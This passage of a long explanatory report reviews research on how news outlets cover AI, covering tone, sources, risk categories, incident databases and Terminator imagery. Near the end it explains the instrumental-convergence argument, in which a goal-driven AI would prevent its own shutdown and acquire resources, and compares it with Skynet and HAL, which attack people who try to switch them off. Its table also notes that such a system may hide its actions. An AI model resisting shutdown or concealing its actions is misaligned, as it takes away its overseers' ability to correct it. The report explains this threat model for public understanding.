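The mix of newspapers may also explain why similar studies get different results. Han Çelik studied the same three papers between 2014 and 2023 and found a balanced but slightly negative tone. Half of that sample came from the Times and only 22% from the Journal. Applying the 2021–22 percentages to that mix would be enough by itself to turn a slightly positive result into a slightly negative one, with harms ahead by about one point. Han Çelik also covered a longer period, which included the first year of ChatGPT, and scored tone with software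 rather than human coders.

### Who gets quoted

Tone varied even more with an article's choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people an article quoted had a stake in the AI product it discussed. They counted university researchers talking about their own inventions as having a stake, because an academic can be as attached to a project as a company is and may also hope for funding.

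Of the 208 articles, 52 quoted only people with such a stake. Benefits dominated in 71% of these and harms in 21%. Another 115 articles quoted both people with a stake and people without one, and benefits dominated in 46% of these and harms in 32%. The remaining 41 articles quoted only people without a stake, or nobody. Benefits dominated in 12% of these and harms in 71%.

The first and last groups are one-sided in almost opposite ways. Critics of the industry usually point to the first, where a company presents its own product without challenge. A reader who saw only the last group would also get a lopsided picture, in which hardly anything works or helps anyone.

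Articles emphasized harms over benefits in 63% of the 35 cases where they quoted politicians or officials, compared with 30% of the 155 where they quoted someone from business. The same was true of 56% of the 32 articles that quoted former company employees and seven of the eight that quoted activists. Articles that quoted experts without a company connection emphasized benefits more often than harms, by 43% to 34%, partly because many of these experts were describing systems they were building themselves.

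The subject of a story affects both its tone and its sources, so an article that quotes a company may be favourable for reasons other than the quote. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match will call the victim's lawyer. These stories would probably differ in tone even if both reporters called the same people.

Reporters can also resist their sources. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% of those in the Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% of those in the Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own criticisms.

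*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by the British researchers Brennen and Nielsen, had already drawn attention to the industry's role. Nielsen cites it as evidence of uncritical coverage. The study examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets and found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. Coverage often treated AI as a private commercial matter, which left little room for the idea that governments might act.

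In the study, a third of distinct sources came from industry. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), misstated this as 33% of articles, which it said "were based on industry sources". The two figures can differ widely. If every article quotes one executive and two other people, a third of the sources come from industry, but all of the articles quote industry. In the American samples, researchers did count articles, and business was quoted in 65% of those studied by Chuan and colleagues and 75% of those studied by Vicsek and colleagues.

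The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) suggests that academics often don't act as a counterweight. Its researchers searched almost four decades of coverage in 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic specialists in AI in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the specialists in each country received none.

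The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between scholars' news mentions and their academic citations. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the citations. After adjusting for career length, field and gender, the researchers estimated that these scholars received 35 times as many mentions as the others in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States. These estimates are very uncertain because a few people received most of the mentions.

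Cause and effect are uncertain here as well. Companies have large press offices and reporters have little time, which would help company scientists get into the news, but companies also hire scientists who are already famous. The study counted only how often scholars' names appeared, so it does not show that those with industry ties said anything misleading.

### Other counts, before and after ChatGPT

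Chuan and colleagues searched five American newspapers up to 2018 and sampled 399 of the articles they found, giving each newspaper and year the same share of the sample as it had of the total. Their sample is therefore weighted heavily toward the Times, as the later one is toward the Journal.

Chuan and colleagues report that 52.9% of the articles discussed at least one benefit and 47.6% at least one risk. They also sorted the articles into four groups of similar size: 96 discussed only benefits, 89 only risks, 99 both and 115 neither. The two sets of figures do not match. The groups contain 195 articles that discussed a benefit, or 48.9%, but Chuan and colleagues report 211. Using the group counts, the lead for benefits shrinks from about 5 points to 2. Either way, the newspapers discussed benefits and risks about equally often.

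The coders also rated how specifically each article described a benefit or risk. Articles were more specific about misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical failings than about any kind of benefit. But they were vague about threats to human existence, runaway technology and unforeseeable dangers. That vagueness supports part of the criticism of doom coverage, since readers heard that AI might destroy humanity without learning how. The ratings also support a complaint about coverage of AI's promised benefits, which articles explained less fully than everyday harms.

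Job losses were among the most frequently mentioned risks in this earlier sample, but by 2021–22 the three elite papers had almost stopped mentioning mass job losses. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the codebooks, since the later study specifically reports the fear of massive losses. Newspapers may also have lost interest after the predicted mass unemployment did not happen.

The most negative of these counts covers British news in the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines from British news outlets between January and 30 May 2023, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI came out. The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Roe and Perkins classed 248 of them (37%) as "impending danger". Another 26% explained the technology or announced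 a new feature. Only 13% described something good that AI could do, and 11% described failures or misuse.

"Impending danger" covered job losses as well as extinction. The examples include a Daily Mail headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk and an Independent headline in which Elon Musk warns of "annihilation". The 37% figure therefore does not show how often British newspapers raised the possibility of AI takeover.

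The sorting was also less strict than in the American studies. Roe and Perkins developed their groups while reading the headlines, which is a legitimate way to explore new material, but they give no figure for agreement between coders. They also contradict themselves at least once, writing that no headline from The Times of London fell into the group for AI's failures and misuse but including a Times headline about a chatbot failing a philosophy exam among their three examples of that group.

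The British study counted headlines, while the American coders read whole articles. The country, kind of outlet and date also differ, so the British result alone can't show that newspapers became gloomier after ChatGPT.

Researchers sometimes disagree about what earlier studies found. Roe and Perkins cite the 2018 British study as evidence that newspapers were sensational about existential threats, but Nielsen, who helped write it, cites it to show that coverage was generally positive and led by industry. The study's published summary supports Nielsen's reading, because it describes amplified claims about AI's value and does not mention existential threats.

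Literature reviews usually conclude that the coverage was positive. Nielsen reports that Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 published studies and found that most reported growing coverage with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A Canadian team described the country's technology news as optimistic, with very few critical voices. In a factsheet, CAIS, a German institute for internet research, also describes reporting as generally optimistic and focused on benefits.

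A review can make a pattern look stronger than it is in the underlying studies, for example by shortening "slightly more positive than negative" to "positive". CAIS lists Chuan and colleagues among the studies that support its description, but in their sample, articles that mentioned only benefits outnumbered those that mentioned only risks by just seven. Reviews of a small field are also likely to draw on many of the same studies, so two reviews that agree are not two independent findings.

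More recent studies done by hand have often measured other things. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, applies four categories to British coverage of big data and generative AI: how journalists explain a technology, how new they make it seem, what using it is like, and whether they judge it good or bad. Of these, the studies of benefits and harms measure only the last. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 pictures that accompanied AI articles in six German print publications in 2019 and 2022–23. They found mostly human figures rather than the robots that critics often complain about, so it is risky to judge newspapers by the robot pictures people happen to remember.

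### From "mostly positive" to "biased"

Even if the reviews are right that most coverage before 2023 favoured AI, this would not show that the coverage was biased. Articles about a vaccine that works, for example, should be mostly positive. To show bias, a researcher needs an independent measure of how good or bad the subject is. The people who counted AI articles had no measure comparable to the scientific consensus on climate change.

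The counts also don't reflect how large each benefit or harm is. Coders in the 2021–22 study recorded possible outcomes the same way as definite ones, unless the article called them unlikely. A hospital's measured reduction in waiting times and an executive's hope of curing cancer would both count as benefits.

The figures on sources are better evidence of a problem, because readers should hear from somebody other than the seller regardless of whether AI is good or bad. In a quarter of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample, the only people quoted had a stake in the product. Some of those articles may still have been entirely accurate. A company that says its translation program handles 50 languages may be telling the truth, and a reporter can check by trying it.

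A critical tone is not a sign of accuracy either. The articles from 2021–22 rarely mentioned "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and when they did, they tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic. The journalists had good reason to call the AI of the time unreliable. But Vicsek and colleagues point out that when journalists describe today's limitations without discussing the future, readers may assume that little will change. ChatGPT came out five months later, and it could still have completely surprised a careful reader of all three newspapers' technology pages.

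## What computers find in large collections of news

Most of the hand-coded samples contain a few hundred articles and end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vicsek and colleagues suspected that newspapers gave catastrophe more space after the release, but testing this takes far more articles than a small team can read. Computers can process a million articles, but they record much less about each one.

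### Three ways to score a sentence

In the simplest kind of sentiment analysis, a program looks up each word's score in a list and adds up the scores. For the headline "AI finds deadly cancers early", a list might give −3 to "deadly", −2 to "cancers" and 0 to the other words. With a total of −5, the program would classify good news as negative. Conversely, the headline "Brilliant AI wins full control of power grid" describes something close to a takeover, but "brilliant" and "wins" would give it a high positive score.

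These mistakes don't always cancel out. If a newspaper prints more articles about AI in medicine, its average score may fall because those articles name diseases, even if they all praise the technology.

Keyword detection looks for particular words, regardless of tone. A program that searches for "killer robots" and "AI" would correctly count "Generals discuss ban on AI killer robots". It would also wrongly count "Our AI vacuum cleaners are not killer robots" and miss "Army tests AI drones that pick their own targets". Topic detection groups articles that share distinctive words, without a list of phrases to search for, and researchers then name each group. They might use the name "automation of labour" for a group whose articles often contain "job", "employment" and "productivity".

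Frame semantics records who does what to whom. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles, which is different from the angle of a news story. A warning has a speaker and a topic. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, give the example "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", where the artists are the speaker and the use of AI images is the topic. In "AI warns swimmers about sharks", AI is the speaker. A sentiment score might rate the two sentences alike, although only the first presents AI as a problem and the second presents it as protecting people.

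### Tone before ChatGPT

Using sentiment analysis, Garvey and Maskal (2020) found no negative bias in New York Times coverage of AI from 1956 to 2018, or in three months of articles about AI from a wide range of outlets in 2017 and 2018. They were testing the common belief that the public fears AI because the news is negative and full of references to the Terminator.

The belief has two parts, that the news is negative and that negative news makes people afraid. Garvey and Maskal's result counts against the first part but doesn't test the second. The result is also an average, in which a thousand mild articles about new products would outweigh fifty frightening ones, even if readers remembered only the fifty.

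Ryazanov and colleagues object that sentiment studies like this one often rely on "black-box methods", which make it hard to see why an article received its score. This is a particular problem for AI coverage, because a word list that treated "intelligence" as praise would raise the score of every article. However, the result for the Times matches that of Fast and Horvitz, who used human raters.

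In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) looked for change over time in 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology publications Wired and Gizmodo, dated January 2010 to May 2021. Their program scored each article by how closely its words were related to a set of positive and negative words, a less crude method than adding up points.

Coverage became more critical over the decade. The two general newspapers were slightly negative on average, at −0.15 for the Times and −0.02 for The Guardian, while Wired averaged 0.08 and Gizmodo 0.32. These gaps are small compared with the variation among articles within each outlet, where the standard deviation was between 0.81 and 1.2. Two articles picked at random from the same outlet would usually differ by more than the averages of any two outlets.

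"Bias" was one of the most frequent negative words. Nguyen and Hekman also searched for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, most often biased data. Examples of bias included job-screening programs that reproduced sexist patterns. Nguyen and Hekman did not search for loss of control, so their results can't show whether fears of a takeover also grew as the tone became more critical.

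The program identified risks using a list of signal words, including "racism" and "sexism" for biased data. It could therefore count a film review that mentions racism as mentioning biased data. The largest topic group, "Robots in Culture", contained 691 articles, and the program marked 22% of them as mentioning biased data. In a check on 210 articles, though, human coders agreed closely with the program.

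### The six months after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They took the 18 free sites from a list of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The sample excluded The Times and The Washington Post, which many earlier studies depend on, because they require a subscription. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, and they ran a program on the 49,120 sentences that contained the term.

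The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its monthly averages rise from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. Even that may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent material.

To measure danger, the researchers chose 19 semantic frames, including warnings, risks, weapons, theft and killing. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings increased most, tripling their share of all the frames the program identified. The frame for risky situations nearly doubled its share.

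Other frames in the same group hardly changed. "Catastrophe" made up about 0.13% of all frames before ChatGPT and 0.12% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. "Weapon" and "killing" did not change significantly either. Talk of extinction could still have increased, because a sentence about "the risk of extinction" could be counted under "risk" rather than "catastrophe".

Sentences with a danger frame also include some in which AI isn't the source of the danger, such as "AI helps bank stop thieves." Two annotators therefore read 200 danger sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. These are percentages of the sentences that contained danger language, not of all AI coverage.

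Much of the change came from specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Chuan and colleagues had found the same vagueness in older articles about threats to human existence.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The period ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement on extinction risk came out, so the "after" half includes an unusually tense month. The mix of sites also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on the news aggregator MSN came from the first half, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI before ChatGPT. Some of the apparent change in coverage may therefore reflect a change in which outlets were writing about AI.

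Company heads and politicians became more prominent too. The frame for leadership, which covers titles such as "CEO" and "president", increased its share by about 70%. The frame for statements, which usually marks quoted or reported speech, grew by more than a third. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened the industry's dominance of AI coverage. This is an inference, because they didn't record who made each statement.

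They also looked for language that describes AI as if it were a person who thinks, believes or speaks. The number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. One cliché seems to explain much of the fall. In the summer of 2022, new image generators led to many articles of the type "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50", which accounted for more than a fifth of the earlier sentences. After ChatGPT, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common. The two annotators agreed on how human a description was for only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The annotator with a computer science background was more likely to see "learning" as an ordinary technical term.

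### Share and volume

A news site can publish many more stories about AI catastrophe even if their share of its AI coverage stays the same. Suppose 5% of a site's AI stories concern catastrophe. If it publishes 500 AI stories in a year, 25 are about catastrophe. If it publishes 5,000 the next year and the share stays at 5%, there are 250. A regular reader could then see a catastrophe story on most working days instead of about once a fortnight.

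Mentions of artificial general intelligence followed a similar pattern. Of the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, 15 mentioned it before ChatGPT and 100 did afterwards, but the share was about 1.9% in both periods. The table also shows their results for danger and human-like language. The numbers of danger articles are estimates from the monthly averages.

| | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
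|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with danger language | about 300 | about 2,260 | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | 15 | 100 | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |
| Sentences that describe AI in human terms | 190 | 1,011 | 3.2% | 2.3% |

All three numbers rose at least fivefold, while one share rose, one stayed the same and one fell.

The sites published about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before ChatGPT and about 377 a month afterwards. If the share of AI articles with that frame had stayed at 37.7%, the growth in AI coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the greater number of articles about AI, and the rest came from a rise in the share that used the danger frame.

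A rise in the number of articles about AI affects some readers more than others. People who read the general news will come across more AI stories of every kind, including frightening ones, while someone who reads exactly ten AI articles a month will notice a change only if the share of frightening ones changes. Press critics are especially affected because they collect examples, and more articles give them more striking headlines to choose from even when the typical article is no more alarming.

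### Which dangers get the space

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counted how often articles used four ways of talking about AI. Of 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, 125,567 mentioned AI, and only 3,207 of those (2.6%) matched any of the four.

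The most common theme was competition, such as an "arms race" between countries or companies, with 1,702 occurrences. "World without work", in which AI replaces human labour, had 688, and "economic gold rush", in which AI creates great wealth, had 670. "Killer robots" was the least common, with 480, or fewer than four for every thousand articles about AI.

That last category was wider than its name, because the search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" as well as "autonomous weapons" and "killer robots". The 480 occurrences therefore include both concern about military weapons and fear of machines outside anyone's control. The method also misses any article that describes these dangers in other words, so the true number is probably higher.

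Killer robots and the world without work both peaked as shares of AI articles in 2015, when killer robots were almost as common as competition. The researchers point to a busy publicity campaign by activists who wanted such weapons banned. By 2020 killer robots had fallen to 0.2% of AI articles, the world without work to 0.5%, and the gold rush, which peaked in 2018, to 0.6%. Imbrie and colleagues concluded that early discussion was mostly about threats and turned to opportunities later.

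Some of this optimism did not come from journalists. The sample included PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Together they account for 301 of the 670 gold-rush occurrences, or 45%, but only 36 of the 480 for killer robots. The New York Times had 121 occurrences of killer robots and seven of the gold rush. A company announcement about the coming AI boom is evidence of what the industry wanted people to hear, and counting it as news makes the press look more enthusiastic than it was.

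More recent studies use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read whole articles and label the risks they describe. Unlike a search for fixed phrases, the model can detect a fear of losing control however a reporter words it. Researchers still need to check the labels against human judgement.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found descriptions of negative effects in 16,312 of them. The researchers then reported how many of those articles mentioned each of six kinds of risk:

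| Kind of risk | Share of articles that report negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
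| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. It is close to AI takeover, since it covers loss of control and AI that acts against human interests as well as extinction. The 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Existential risk therefore didn't dominate the news in those years by number of articles, though its stories may have been more prominent or memorable than others. The study didn't measure whether a story was on a front page or how many people read it.

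The percentages make the ranking look more secure than it is. The researchers started with 12 categories and dropped six that the model did not recognise reliably enough. In the six they kept, the model found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had marked, but in some, only 60% to 65% of its labels matched the coders'. When the researchers checked the model's labels, they judged about 15% of them plainly wrong and many of the other mismatches reasonable alternatives.

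Coverage differed somewhat with outlets' politics. Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to sort outlets from left to right. In articles about negative effects, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Outlets at both ends of the scale generally reported more risks than those rated least biased. Mentions of existential risk were more common in Europe (9%) than in North America (6.7%).

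*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses a published list of seven risk categories, and the model's labels matched human judgement much better than before. The list has no separate category for existential risk, so the results can't be used to check the earlier ranking. Extinction comes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that don't work well. In the United States, 20% of the articles that reported negative effects mentioned something in that category.

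The six-country study is more useful for showing how counting stories by category can hide differences between them. American right-wing and left-wing outlets both wrote about failures of AI safety, but in the examples that Allaham and colleagues give, left-wing outlets described chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-wing outlets wrote about machines that could "annihilate humankind" or escape human control.

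Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about negative effects and 24.9% of left-wing outlets', but the two groups covered different kinds of discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage programs that turned down black and other minority applicants, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified her. Right-wing outlets also mentioned deliberate misuse more often (43.1% against 36.2%) and social, economic and environmental harm less often (25.7% against 36.7%).

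Both studies use articles that a program could download, so they include few from subscription newspapers. The hand-coded American studies were mostly about subscription newspapers, so comparing counts from before and after 2022 often means comparing different parts of the press as well as different years. Both studies also end in October 2024, nearly two years before extinction warnings filled the news again in September 2026. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) is more recent and describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news stories about AI, but a story can be cautionary without mentioning extinction, for example by urging parents to check what a chatbot tells their children.

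### Harms reported by the media

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a database of AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. Harm means injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

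A commercial service groups news articles from around the world into events, so that forty articles about the same crash count once. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. Of about 1,000 AI-related events each day, around 10 enter the database according to one passage on the OECD's page, and about 30 according to another. On either figure, at least 97% of AI events in the news involve no harm or near miss that meets the definition.

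*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the database held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. More than a third of its entries were about harm that had not happened. The separate AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions, listed 1,460 incidents. These totals depend heavily on who collects the cases and how, so neither measures how much harm AI has done.

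In a conference presentation in January 2026, the OECD reported that the number of AI incidents in the news was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. A headline about a record number of AI incidents could therefore be accurate even if harm made up no more of AI news than before.

The topics within that stable share have changed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing proportion of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. According to TIME, reports of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Before 2023, the reports often concerned self-driving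 cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, reports of deepfake videos have outnumbered reports on those three topics combined.

These are mostly harms that people commit with AI, and Ryazanov and colleagues had already found fraud and abuse behind much of the language about danger in early 2023. An incident database is badly suited to measuring coverage of takeover, because it records events. It would include a machine that broke into a power station, but it might never include a gradual handover to machines, which need not injure anyone or break a law.

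## Science fiction in news stories, read closely

Somebody has to read a news story to find out what role science fiction plays in it. The programs that label thousands of articles process only the words, so if an editor puts a photograph of a chrome skeleton with red eyes above a sober article about a research centre, the program records a sober article. Counts of film references don't show whether a reporter brought up *The Terminator* to explain a fear, to spread it or to laugh at it.

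### Picture, headline, question and plot

In 2012 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its subjects were AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, recalls that some tabloids called it the "centre for Terminator studies".

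One observer reviewed 16 news stories about the centre. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only one story, in New Scientist, had no such picture and mentioned neither Arnold Schwarzenegger nor HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In The Guardian, the Terminator appeared only in the header, above a short, clear article by Rees that contained no science fiction. The American radio network NPR covered the centre for about 30 seconds, including a clip of "Hasta la vista, baby".

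This count proves very little about the press. Whoever made it gave no rule for choosing the 16 stories, and no second person checked them. Even in a random sample, eight out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. An editor is also more likely to think of the Terminator for a story about human extinction than for one about AI in banking. But the count does show that news stories could use a film about robots to represent a centre that also studies three other subjects.

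Interviewers sometimes bring up *Terminator* when they ask about AI risk. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper on the podcast *The Weeds*. He played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said it was about AI getting out of control and threatening humanity, and asked, "is that for real?" The question is awkward for anyone who takes the risk seriously, because it's hard to say yes without sounding mad, or to say no without seeming to dismiss the danger. Piper answered that the risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that hate people had damaged work on it. The pseudonymous essayist skluug, who reproduces the exchange in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, would have answered yes.

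A writer can also borrow the plot of a film without naming one. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examines a Daily Mail article from March 2023. Its writer asked whether people were creating a monster that would "enslave rather than serve us", reported that some computers seemed to have minds of their own, and called killer robots a "battlefield reality". The article contains the awakening, rebellion and war of a film plot, alongside worries about jobs, schools, privacy and a chatbot's political leanings.

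Scientists and executives sometimes introduce the science fiction that appears in news stories. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn, in an article in The Independent, against dismissing highly intelligent machines as fiction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "Her" when the company gave ChatGPT a lifelike voice in May 2024. *Her* is a film about a man who falls in love with a voice assistant, and a reporter who mentioned it in a story about the launch was reporting what happened.

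### What the pictures show

AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* objects that news articles about AI tend to use pictures of humanoid robots and blue backgrounds with floating numbers, although most of these articles are about finding patterns in data. Such pictures hide that AI is a tool people use. The Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem compares putting a robot above a story about language models to putting a photograph of a pear above a story about apples. The journalist who introduces her in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* admits having used such images too. Some of these clichés also appear in advertising. *From Humanoid to Human*, published by the stock picture company Getty Images, says humanlike robots were once the main way brands depicted AI.

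The German picture count only partly supports these complaints. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that people were the most common objects in the pictures, at about 45% in both periods, usually because the picture showed someone from the article. Robots fell from 16% of the objects in 2019 to 7% in 2022–23, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. Only 8% of the later articles about chatbots and other generative AI had a robot picture.

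In 2019 the six publications printed about 35 robots in 150 pictures, and in 2022–23 they printed 67 in 668. A regular reader would have seen nearly twice as many robots in the second period, even though each picture was less than half as likely to contain one. The robots also became more alike, with 97% of them humanlike, up from 80%.

These were serious print newspapers and magazines, so the results may not apply to websites, where editors often depend on free or cheap stock images. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also describe an automated study by Zhai and colleagues (2024), who found that robots were the most common kind of AI picture and became more so between 2015 and 2019. But Zhai and colleagues didn't name all the news outlets they used, so the two results are hard to compare. In a third study, people appeared in 72% of AI pictures in The New York Times and 85% in China Daily,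 but pictures of AI applications typically showed a humanlike robot. The critics and the researchers who counted pictures may therefore both be right, since most pictures show people, but editors who want to show the AI itself often choose a robot.

The language of Dutch newspapers seems to have changed in a similar direction. Innovation Origins' *Time of metaphors like metal losers for robots is over* reports on a study by Jessy de Cooker, who read articles from five Dutch newspapers. In 1971 one of them called an early robot "a metal loser", and in the 1980s AI could be called a "digital dictator". Such metaphors were less common in articles from this century. De Cooker told Innovation Origins that journalists and readers now know more about the technology and need fewer comparisons. De Cooker had expected many stock images of ones and zeros, but found many original illustrations instead.

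Pictures of AI weapons raise a separate problem because the weapons exist. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) describes pictures of metallic humanoids that carry guns, march in ranks or press nuclear buttons. The name "killer robots" encourages such pictures, and some outlets print them with a caption saying that killer robots do not look like this. Campaigners also use robot imagery. Stop Killer Robots, which wants an international ban on autonomous weapons, has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, and diplomats arriving at a conference on the subject in Vienna in April 2024 saw a cut-out metal robot.

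Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, objects that references to the Terminator make these weapons seem far off when armed forces are already developing and using them. Nadibaidze adds that armies mostly plan to use AI alongside soldiers, including to analyse data, advise commanders and organise supplies. The difficult questions are then about who is responsible when a person acts on a machine's advice, but a picture of a robot with a gun leaves that person out.

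Realistic photographs can mislead too. Editors often illustrate articles on autonomous weapons with the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that is not an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze gives examples of each type of picture but doesn't count them, so the article doesn't show how common each type is.

### Skynet and the researchers' argument

In *Terminator 2*, the American military puts a computer system called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. It later uses armed robots to hunt the survivors.

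skluug reduces the researchers' argument to two claims: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. A further step explains why this would be dangerous. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to maximise a factory's output. Output would fall if someone switched the system off, if a manager ordered a slowdown or if the factory ran short of electricity. A system that plans well would have reasons to prevent all three, although nobody told it to and it bears nobody any ill will. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom's well-known version, from 2003, is about an AI that makes paperclips. The Daily Mail article mentioned it too, so its readers got a piece of the researchers' argument along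 with the monster.

Skynet attacks people to protect itself, according to skluug, who went back to the dialogue of the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it acts when people try to shut it down. People who reject the comparison with *Terminator* often say, mistakenly, that the film is about machines that hate humanity. HAL also turns on its crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. On motive, the films are closer to the researchers' argument than many researchers acknowledge. But Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, whereas the factory system needs only a goal and the ability to plan.

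| | In the *Terminator* films | In the researchers' argument | What a reader of the film version may misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A machine wakes up and defends itself | A system pursues a badly specified goal, and people are in the way | Watches for consciousness or malice as the warning sign |
| Body | Armed robots | Software that acts through computer networks and through people | Feels safe because robots are clumsy |
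| Speed | 25 days to self-awareness, then immediate war | Disputed, from a rapid seizure of control to a loss over many years | Expects one unmistakable moment |
| Visibility | Open war | The system may hide what it is doing, or a handover may look like ordinary business | Assumes that everyone would notice |
| Remedy | Fighters destroy the machines, or the research behind them | Better-specified goals, testing, monitoring and limited access, or a halt to development | Thinks of soldiers rather than engineers and regulators |

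The robot photograph misrepresents even the film. Skynet defeats humanity while it is still software connected to missiles, before it has a robot army. A picture of a control room would illustrate that part of the plot more accurately.

The film version can also make readers too hopeful. In the films, people and machines fight on fairly equal terms, and the machines never invent anything that people can't understand or resist. skluug suspects this is because the films wouldn't work otherwise. The resistance would have much less chance against a superintelligence. But the films are a useful corrective to the common idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine, since Skynet attacks because people try to shut it down.

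The plot of *The Terminator* is a poor fit for a gradual handover to machines. *WALL-E* fits better, because its people have let machines do everything for them. The Center for AI Safety, the American organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, used the film to explain "enfeeblement", its term for growing human dependence on machines. *WALL-E* has no war against a robot army, so it would be an odd choice to illustrate a story about extinction.

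### Whether reporters should drop the comparison

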